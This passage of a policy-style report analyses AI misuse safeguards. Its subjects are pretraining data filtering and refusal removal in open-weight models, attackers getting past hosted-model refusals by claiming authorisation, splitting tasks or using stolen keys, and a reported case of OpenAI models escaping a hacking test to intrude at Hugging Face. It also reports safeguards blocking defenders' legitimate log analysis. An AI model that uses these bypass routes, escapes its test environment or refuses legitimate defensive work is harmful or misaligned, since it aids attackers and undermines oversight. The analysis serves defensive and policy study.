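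The likely reason is that these methods hide knowledge without removing it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found good evidence of this in *Deep Ignorance* when they trained several protected models further on text unrelated to the suppressed biology. Models that had undergone one of the best erasing methods soon answered the biology questions again, although the new text could not have taught them the answers. Models that had never learned the biology did not improve.

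### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues had trained those models themselves, from scratch, on 550 billion tokens of filtered documents. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. A program searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology, and over 90% of documents passed without further checks. In the strictest version, the program discarded the rest. In a milder version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

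The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training.

Removing whole documents from training data discards harmless text and misses dangerous passages in documents that look harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models they had the resources to train were too weak to show any dangerous abilities. With token filtering, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered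 model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was about a thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the strongest open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than these.

Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to recognise and refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. After the same refusal training, a model with medical tokens filtered from its training data refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary questions.

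Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second measure to filtering. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, the attacker would need 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest.

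### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Even after a twentyfold increase, 2.09 million tokens is very little text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this attack needs about 1.3 × 10^16 operations. A data-centre chip that performs 400 trillion a second would finish in about half a minute.

That figure is not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as restored when it could predict medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer exam questions. But the longer attack is also cheap, at about $50 per run according to an estimate by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

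A larger model costs more to retrain. Retraining a model with 753 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.3, on the same 300 million tokens would take roughly 940 chip-hours, or $1,900 at $2 per chip-hour. Even if it needed ten times as many tokens, the cost would be roughly $19,000, which a well-known criminal group could easily afford.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, experimented on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins instead of from text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, though mostly for a single family of viruses, and left them about as good at everything else. Training on the missing sequences restored the lost ability. This cost more for larger models, but only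 $47 to $79 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is not much of an obstacle, because an attacker who can fine-tune a model at all needs little extra computing to continue for a few thousand more steps. They think the shortage of good training material may be a bigger problem for attackers. The documents and test questions they used had cost their makers over $200,000, even though the material is fairly harmless. Compiling truly dangerous material would take more expertise. The same shortage does not protect protein models, because the sequences that Maiwald and colleagues left out came from a public database.

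Only one person has to restore the knowledge, and they can upload the result for everyone else, as people already do with models whose refusals they have removed. A safeguard in open weights therefore has to withstand the most capable person who is willing to publish the altered model. Filtering may have an advantage that is not included in cost estimates. Many people remove refusals because they object to censorship, but probably few of them would compile a training set on pathogens.

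### Why filtering suits pathogens better than programming

Filtering training data works when a developer can separate the dangerous material from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is possible for precise scientific facts, which appear in a small share of documents and are unlikely to be worked out by a model on its own. But a model needs no special facts to be rude or willing to help with a crime. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs to have seen some bad behaviour to recognise it.

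Hacking skill is harder to keep out of a model than knowledge of virology, because breaking into computers requires much of the same knowledge of programming languages, operating systems and networks as building and repairing software. A developer could remove manuals written for criminals from the training data, but the model would still learn most of the skill from ordinary code. To prevent that, the developer would have to make the model worse at programming, one of the main things customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues give coding as an example of this conflict between safety and commercial aims.

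In experiments by Glarou and Jaggi and by Rathi and Radford, filtering medicine out of the training data also made models somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine, but hardly affected their performance in more distant subjects. Attacking software and defending it overlap far more than medicine and biology do.

A model can also learn to hack through practice, as GLM-5.3 did, and filtering the documents used in the first stage of training would not have prevented this. Models can't practice biology as quickly, so what they learn from documents matters more there.

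### When the user supplies the documents

A model whose training data was filtered to remove some knowledge can still use that knowledge if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding an erasing method to the filtering stopped the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

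Real users could attach papers themselves or give the model a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a model may not add much, since a person with the same search tool could find and read the paper. This argument is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where the hard part is knowing which papers to look for and how to combine them. People trained in a field search its literature better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has directly tested this with large models, so it is hard to say how much protection filtering gives against a terrorist whose model can browse the web.

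### Wrong answers, by design and by accident

Mark Russinovich of Microsoft assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals. In *Fool's Gold* (2026), he trained models to behave normally as released, but to answer dangerous requests with plausible mistakes once someone strips their refusals. A procedure might have one wrong quantity or temperature, with nothing to mark it as wrong. He aims to make the stripped model's answers too unreliable to act on, since testing a procedure for a chemical or biological weapon takes time and money.

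The method met its targets on seven of eight models. After those seven had their refusals removed, 51% to 90% of their answers to dangerous requests contained a mistake that a judging model classed as fatal to the procedure. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in models that had their refusals removed but lacked the defence.

This defence has serious limits. An attacker can sample many answers and compare them, which recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test questions on one model and for considerably more on some others. Someone who can check the answers against another source does better. The defence also fails if the original model is public, because the attacker can download that instead, so it cannot protect models that have already been released. It does not prevent jailbreaks of the released version. A deliberately wrong procedure could also injure someone.

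The idea probably suits chemistry and biology better than hacking, where an attacker can run a program and immediately see whether it works. Even an imperfect version could make criminals less willing to trust models that strangers have modified.

Removing refusals can also distort a model's judgement when nobody has set a trap. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model with versions whose refusals someone else had removed. The models predicted whether shares in 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in a given week, making 21,600 predictions in total over 18 weeks and repeated runs. The original models never refused the task, so removing refusals should have made no difference.

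Yet the modified versions predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words that express doubt. Their stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose clearly in Qwen. None of the models showed any skill at the task, so the experiment does not establish that the modified versions were less capable. It does suggest that a criminal who runs one as an agent will get behavior slightly different from the original's, in ways that are hard to predict. That is a nuisance for the criminal, but the effect is much too small to rely on as protection.

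### Testing the worst case before release

People will alter an open-weight model once it is released, so a developer can better judge the risks of a release by altering the model first. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with expert knowledge of training, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars for computing. Such an attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss itself.

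The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which cut refusals almost to zero without reducing the model's general ability. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as good as they could at dangerous biology and hacking, and gave it a web browser.

The researchers compared the result mainly with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Training it for hacking changed little. On the simulated networks, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from managing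 time badly, misusing tools or abandoning good approaches too early, and had little to do with security.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so the marginal risk may have been smaller than it looked. They advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well, since small increases add up.

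In the test, partial filtering appeared to make little difference. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that had trained on the full amount. A model can apparently learn a great deal from the half that remains. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed nearly everything it could find on the subject.

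A worst-case test gives only a lower bound on how dangerous a model can be made. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try adding back the documents that had been filtered out of the training data. An attacker with better data or a later training method might make the model more dangerous than they did.

Even so, such a test is much more informative than counting refusals, because simple methods can often get past refusals, as they did with GLM-5.3. Casper and colleagues know of no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer has reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. The reassuring result for gpt-oss is also no longer a good guide to other models, because gpt-oss failed on every simulated network in 2025, but Kimi K3.1 Pro took over a whole one in 2026.

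### Developers who want no safeguards

All these measures depend on the developer being willing to filter the data before training, test the finished model at its most dangerous, and keep the weights private if the tests show it is too dangerous to release. A developer that wants an unrestricted model can skip every step, as a state building one for its own hackers presumably would.

Nor can careful developers prevent much if an equally capable open-weight model lacks such protection, because attackers will simply use that one.

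## How attackers respond to safeguards on hosted models

Most of the AI-assisted attacks that investigators have described in detail used hosted American models. This suggests that the models attackers can run on their own machines are less helpful, since few attackers would otherwise have a reason to use a model that its developer monitors. But investigators are much more likely to notice the use of hosted models than private ones, so these cases can't show how many attackers have already switched. Refusals usually failed to stop the attacks they described. Monitoring sometimes stopped them, though often after the first victims had lost data.

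### A Chinese espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding flaws, writing exploits, trying stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People picked the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while its operator worked for two to ten minutes.

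The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. These tactics got past Claude's refusal training, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the victims. By then the group had apparently passed its access to some networks on to other teams, and banning its Claude accounts could not revoke that access.

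The group could have run a Chinese open-weight model without any American company watching. AISI estimated that such models were six to ten months behind at hacking in 2025, and the group evidently thought the better model was worth the risk of exposure. Even Claude sometimes invented results, including passwords that did not work, and a weaker model would probably have wasted more of the operators' time. The risk may also have seemed small, because state hackers can replace a banned account and their own police are unlikely to arrest them.

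### A hacker with a stolen copy of Claude

The hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies had far fewer resources than a state group, and his installation of Claude was stolen. According to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, he got it in February 2026 by copying a web developer's entire server to a machine he controlled. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that he kept other stolen copies of Claude in compressed folders, so he probably did this routinely. An identity check at sign-up does little to stop someone who takes over an existing customer's software.

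Claude also helped him estimate how much ransom his victims might pay. He described the question as security research, and Claude ranked the companies by dollar value in a report titled "Goldmine". According to Help Net Security, the logs contain no sign that he made money.

The investigators' logs came from a server the attacker had broken into, not from Anthropic or OpenAI. He had installed the agents there, and the server's owner copied his files before cleaning the machine. Agent programs save their sessions on the computer where they run, so one connected to an open-weight model could leave the same trail. The case is good evidence that refusals failed and that he was careless, but little evidence that hosting a model helps catch criminals.

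### What other attackers' logs contain

Cisco Talos collected many more such logs, which attackers had exposed online by mistake, and published its analysis in August 2026. The attackers usually said that they owned the target, had permission to test it, or were taking part in a hacking competition, and the model complied, so they did not need sophisticated jailbreaks. Some spread a task over several sessions. One Russian-speaking fraudster wrote the claim of permission into the agent's permanent memory so that he did not have to repeat it each time.

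The models did resist some requests. A man with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test his home network. The model built it, then began to object when it became clear that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. He already had the basic tool, but he had to argue with the model each time he wanted it fixed. In other logs, models repeatedly demanded that novices looking for flaws in companies' websites prove they had permission.

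Attackers' skill mattered more than refusals, which mainly hindered the least dangerous people. Novices got tools that technically worked but could not improve them much, while experienced hackers built systems that found previously unknown flaws or ran whole intrusions unattended. One such system, Hephaestus, gave each of more than a dozen agents a narrow task described in neutral words, and Cisco Talos found little or no sign that a model refused.

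According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), most of the attackers whose logs Cisco Talos found online used closed models. This overstates how common closed models are among attackers in general, because Cisco Talos mostly looked for the prompt histories of programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and because careful attackers, who have the best reasons to run a private model, are the least likely to leave their logs online.

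### Using someone else's account or machine

Attackers can also avoid a ban without giving up the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. His program rotated the keys so that his requests blended in with the owners' requests. He broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he tracked. Members of the extortion group ShinyHunters also used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

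A stolen API key lets an attacker use a hosted model for free under an innocent customer's name. Monitoring can still detect what the attacker does, but the account's history and identity check are the customer's, and closing the account also cuts off the customer.

Other attackers take over models that companies run themselves. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and attackers sent it the complete instructions for their agent. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the instructions told the hijacked model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person, scanning for new targets, stealing databases and passwords, and installing programs that mine cryptocurrency. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from outside, mostly from people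 or programs looking for usable models and trying stolen keys.

Hijacking removes the need for hardware, one of the main obstacles to using a large open-weight model. An amateur who cannot afford eight data-centre chips may be able to find a company that has left such a model open to the internet. The model's developer cannot see this use, although the company running it could. The agent's instructions included a jailbreak, so its operators evidently expected some of the models they hijacked to have safeguards.

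### Signs of a move to open-weight models

By late summer 2026, companies that track attackers had described them using a growing mix of models, but had not reported a clear move away from hosted ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), from October, reported that people the company had banned increasingly seemed to use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), from February, said that attackers might use different models at different stages of an operation. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use, which could involve hosted models, open ones or both.

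Some attackers have tried hard to get access to the best hosted models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Other criminals sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly ran on a different model, which suggests that buyers valued Claude. A Russian espionage group used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it, in a campaign against Ukrainian and other European targets. Microsoft had separately described the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi in July, so Anthropic is not the only source for that part of the account.

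Attackers also show signs of interest in open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that, a week after GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint, who had followed the discussions, said that much of the AI-written malware in real attacks was still not very good.

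Developers' reports cannot establish how attackers respond to safeguards, because each developer sees only the misuse of its own models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations in the year to March 2026. If that number falls next year, attackers may have given up, moved to private models, or learned to hide better. Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. After an intrusion in July, Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agent but did not know which model had carried them out.

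Almost all of these cases also predate the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August 2026, and all of them predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. Attackers who preferred Claude when open-weight models were clearly worse may have less reason to prefer it now. They also had little reason to leave while they could get help just by saying they had permission. Their continued use of hosted models is therefore some evidence both that substitutes were worse and that the safeguards did little to hinder them.

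### How hard hosted safeguards are to defeat

The failures so far mostly involve hacking requests to older or less protected models. Safeguards can be much stronger. In December 2025 AISI reported that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, but that finding them was taking longer. For biological misuse, the search took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

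Seven hours is not long for a professional with several weeks available. But AISI's testers are professional safeguard attackers, and most would-be attackers would need longer or never succeed. Real attackers also risk losing their accounts while they try. The safeguard is therefore much better at stopping amateurs than well-resourced groups, unless someone sells the jailbreak to amateurs.

Safeguards against hacking are harder to make strict because security professionals ask for help with exploits every day. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models "are in a tough spot" because they have to support this work.

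Anthropic's strongest public models have stricter safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos in the period its September report covers. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects, and the public could use Fable 5 for only three days in June and about two more months of that period. Simple jailbreaks also failed on protected Claude models when Anthropic compared them with GLM-5.3, which is consistent with the report's finding, but Anthropic ran that comparison too.

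### What blocked attackers do next

When a safeguard works, the attacker may switch models, give up, or carry on with less help. Researchers call the first response displacement. The clearest example is a Spanish-speaking hacker in the Cisco Talos logs, who had built an agent to attack small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. His first model refused, and he spent a long time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, with records of over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. The refusal delayed him but may not have prevented anything.

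Other attackers keep using the hosted model and accept less than they wanted. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the securityforces would act against them. Claude refused, so he attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. He kept producing propaganda, but without naming those people, which was the most dangerous part.

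Nobody has a good count of the attackers who give up, because an attack that never happens leaves no victim and often no log. Their number matters most when substitutes are good. In the earlier example of 1,000 attackers, a safeguard blocked 900, and if all 900 moved to a substitute with a 4.5% chance of success, the safeguard prevented only 4.5 attacks. If instead 500 switch to the substitute, 200 give up, and 200 stay with the hosted model but get so much less help that their chance of success falls from 5% to 2.5%, the safeguard prevents 17.5 attacks. These shares are invented, but the result depends heavily on how attackers respond, which nobody has measured.

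People with little skill or commitment are probably the most likely to give up. The Telegram hacker knew where to find an uncensored model and how to connect it to his agent. Someone who has only used a chatbot in a browser might not, but that matters less as modified models get easier to install.

### Which models could help Hugging Face

Safeguards also block people trying to stop an attack. The best-known case is the intrusion at Hugging Face, which the company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* dates to July 9–13, 2026. An AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

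Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) explains that the company wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the attacker's log and find out which keys the attacker had touched. It first tried leading hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It did not name the blocked models; James reported that they were Fable 5 and Opus.

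On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype, which had escaped from a hacking test through an unknown flaw in the surrounding software. OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test, so the incident is not evidence of how easily attackers can defeat a hosted model's safeguards.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. The hacker with the stolen Claude got help by describing a crime as an authorised test, while Hugging Face had an honest purpose but was sending real attack code. A safeguard that checks only the text of a request can easily allow the first and block the second. OALABS Research had the same trouble when Claude repeatedly flagged its attempts to build a tool for analysing the hacker's logs. One of its researchers argued against adding more restrictions, because they would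 hurt legitimate testers and hackers could use a more permissive model such as Kimi.

Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than Andrew Ng, who used the episode to argue for open models. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. This is good advice for a company with the hardware and staff to run such a model, but many smaller organisations have neither.

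### Vetted access

The main alternative is to give known defenders a hosted model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, to which it added Hugging Face after the intrusion. Vetting helps establish who is asking and why, which can't be determined from the request alone.

A developer could enrol the security companies that smaller organisations would call after an attack, so that a hospital, for example, would not have to apply for access while its systems were down. Defenders would still have to send their logs to an outside company, which Hugging Face avoided by running GLM-5.2 itself.

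It is also hard to decide whom to trust. One attacker Anthropic disrupted claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. The attacker and the former intern might both have looked like suitable applicants to a programme that checked only their experience.

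Attackers can also steal access from someone who has passed the checks. Anthropic reports that some groups are already trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and members of trusted-access programmes. A stolen vetted account would be worth more than an ordinary one because the model would refuse fewer requests. Developers therefore need to watch vetted accounts at least as closely as others, even though the legitimate users of these accounts will often send requests that look like attacks.

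## What defenders gain from the delay

Holding a model back protects people only if defenders use the time to fix something. Project Glasswing is the clearest test so far, because Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview almost five months before anyone could download a model that was about as good at building exploits. The partners found flaws much faster than developers could fix them, and some fixes took a long time to reach users. In biology, the main defences probably take years to put in place, so most of the work would still be undone after a delay of a few months.

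### What the Glasswing partners found

Anthropic began its restricted cybersecurity AI programme in April 2026 with about 50 partners whose software many other organisations depend on. It expanded the programme in June, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*.

In the first month, most partners each found hundreds of flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

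The count of serious flaws soon rose well above the 10,000 from those first weeks. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's later count of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of these were serious. The figures come from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, but that multiple is a guess about the partners who did not answer.

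In October Anthropic also opened its models to more defenders, with three levels of access for vetted security teams. It tested the safeguards on Opus 5.5 with 50 attack tasks. They blocked all 50 for ordinary customers, 46 for teams at the first level, which are approved only for defensive work, and none for teams at the second level, which are approved to carry out test attacks.

### Flaws found, fixes written and fixes installed

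Finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a fix and they install it. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which was separate from the partners' work, shows how long writing the fix can take. By May 22, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Anthropic and six security firms had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that about 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75.

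Anthropic publishes its progress in two places, a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual flaws, and the two disagree. Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard for May. The later figures come from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). They cover flaws of every severity in the open-source scan:

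| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Fixed, according to the dashboard | Fixed, according to the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 97 | Not given |
| September 8 | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | Not given | 217 |

The September figures are the closest to the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Garrity divides the 202 fixes by all 26,153 findings and gets 0.8%. That understates progress, because nobody had yet checked most of the findings, and some were duplicates or false alarms. Maintainers had received about 2,500 reports, so they had fixed between 8% and 17% of what they knew about. Even at 17%, most of the reported flaws were still unfixed when attackers got a comparable model.

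The partners probably did better with their own software, because a company can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer. It is unclear how many flaws they had fixed by then. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to fix over 2,100 flaws. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

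Open-source fixes are slow mainly because people have to do the checking. Someone must reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. The maintainers then need a repair that does not break anything else, and repairing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. They were already dealing with a flood of poor reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In May, many of the flaws were still within the software industry's usual 90-day limit for keeping a reported flaw secret, so Anthropic expected more fixes to follow.

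The quality of the reports matters too, because false alarms take up time that maintainers could spend on real flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, confirmed six as low in severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and is openly critical of Glasswing, but most of its figures come from Anthropic's own records.

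Slow reporting also gives attackers more time to find the flaws themselves. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it, and if other researchers can find these flaws independently, attackers can too.

Users remain exposed until they install the fix, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime. Mozilla publishes corrected code for Firefox before the update reaches users, so anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 did this for six recent Firefox releases. With $1,000 of computing, it could build a web page that read any file on a visitor's computer and stole passwords saved in the browser, without the visitor doing anything more than loading the page.

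Firefox is a favourable case because it updates itself on most computers. A hospital that has to test every update by hand will stay exposed for much longer. If Glasswing leads to thousands of new fixes, each one also gives attackers a clue to a flaw in software that hasn't been updated yet. The project still leaves people safer in the end, but some may be at greater risk for a while.

### The attacks of October

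On October 6, Lambert remarked that little had visibly changed since GLM-5.3's release. Blanco summarised this as a claim that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to the model, which is more specific than what Lambert said. Lambert expected such models to speed up existing trends in hacking without causing a sudden jump in risk.

PHP2Shell followed two weeks later. It was a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and had been there for about ten years. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that several groups found the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The groups planned to distribute the repair before announcing the flaws, but the news came out more than six hours early.

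Attackers took only days to exploit the flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA first said it had not seen any attacks using them. Five days later it confirmed that there were some and gave federal agencies until October 29 to fix their systems, according to Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*.

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes one of these attacks, which researchers at the Israeli security company Dream reconstructed. They observed it on October 25 and suspect it came from China. The attacker found about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, checked their software versions, and selected 240 targets by country and version. An automated program then used PHP2Shell together with a Linux flaw that had been public since May to take full control of 25 servers, three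 of them in a network affiliated with the US government.

The attacker's machines had Claude Code installed, along with a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. This isn't evidence about GLM-5.3, and it doesn't establish that the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, since DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, also host their models. Dream inferred from the style of almost 40 scripts that AI had helped write them, but it is not possible to tell from style which model was used.

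In a second case from October, criminals who work with the ransomware groups INC and The Gentlemen targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). They used hosted commercial models, and a person approved each step. When a model refused, they described the attack as an authorised test instead of switching to another model. They mostly got in through known flaws, including one catalogued in 2024. Mythos Preview could not have helped one victim by finding new flaws, because that victim had used the same password for its remote access, servers, backups and security software.

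In November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) listed many more incidents in *Cybersecurity Monday*, including the loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The list is poor evidence about AI because it combines break-ins with accidents, such as a router upgrade that grounded flights, but it makes October's problems look less like a single bad month.

### What a lack of attributed attacks can show

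When an attacker runs GLM-5.3 privately, no developer has logs of its use, so attribution usually depends on the attacker making a mistake. Attribution also takes time, because a victim may not notice an intrusion for months and may never publish the details.

Suppose each serious attack that uses GLM-5.3 has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of being publicly traced to the model within five weeks. If there were ten such attacks, the chance that none would be traced is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the absence of traced attacks would be very weak evidence that there had been few. With 100 attacks, that chance would be 0.6%, so the absence of traced attacks would be strong evidence that there had been far fewer than 100. But if each attack had only a 1% chance of being traced, there would be a 37% chance that none of 100 attacks was traced.

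Lambert's observation is evidence against predictions of sudden, widespread disruption, but hardly any evidence against a moderate rise in ordinary break-ins. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down power grids or payment systems in September, everyone would have noticed, even without knowing which model was involved. Researchers could better detect a moderate rise in break-ins by comparing the total number of attacks before and after the release than by waiting for someone to link an attack to a model.

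VulnCheck tracked 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic or its partners had discovered, and attackers had exploited only two. The low number could mean that the flaws are not very useful to attackers, which is VulnCheck's interpretation. It could also mean that Glasswing is succeeding, because attackers have little chance to use a flaw that defenders find and fix before attackers know about it.

### Whether attackers gain more from the same tools

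Many security experts think AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on something older than the iPhone. An attacker can use a model to write exploits for known flaws, test them and try them on tens of thousands of machines during a lunch break. The airport has to get approval, find a budget and test the change before it can replace one computer.

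Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, agrees that attackers are ahead, but told Lake this could be temporary. In future, an AI running alongside a website might install urgent fixes by itself without interrupting service. That would shorten the slowest part of the process, but organisations would have to trust an AI to change working systems. According to The Hacker News, the security companies 1Password and Veracode have shown that AI-written fixes can introduce new flaws.

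Lambert adds that open models help to balance attack and defence, and that people are good at coping without a clear plan. When the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, he took it as a sign that the system was working. That is too optimistic, because strained responders have less capacity for the next emergency. He is right, though, that much of the defensive work happens out of public view.

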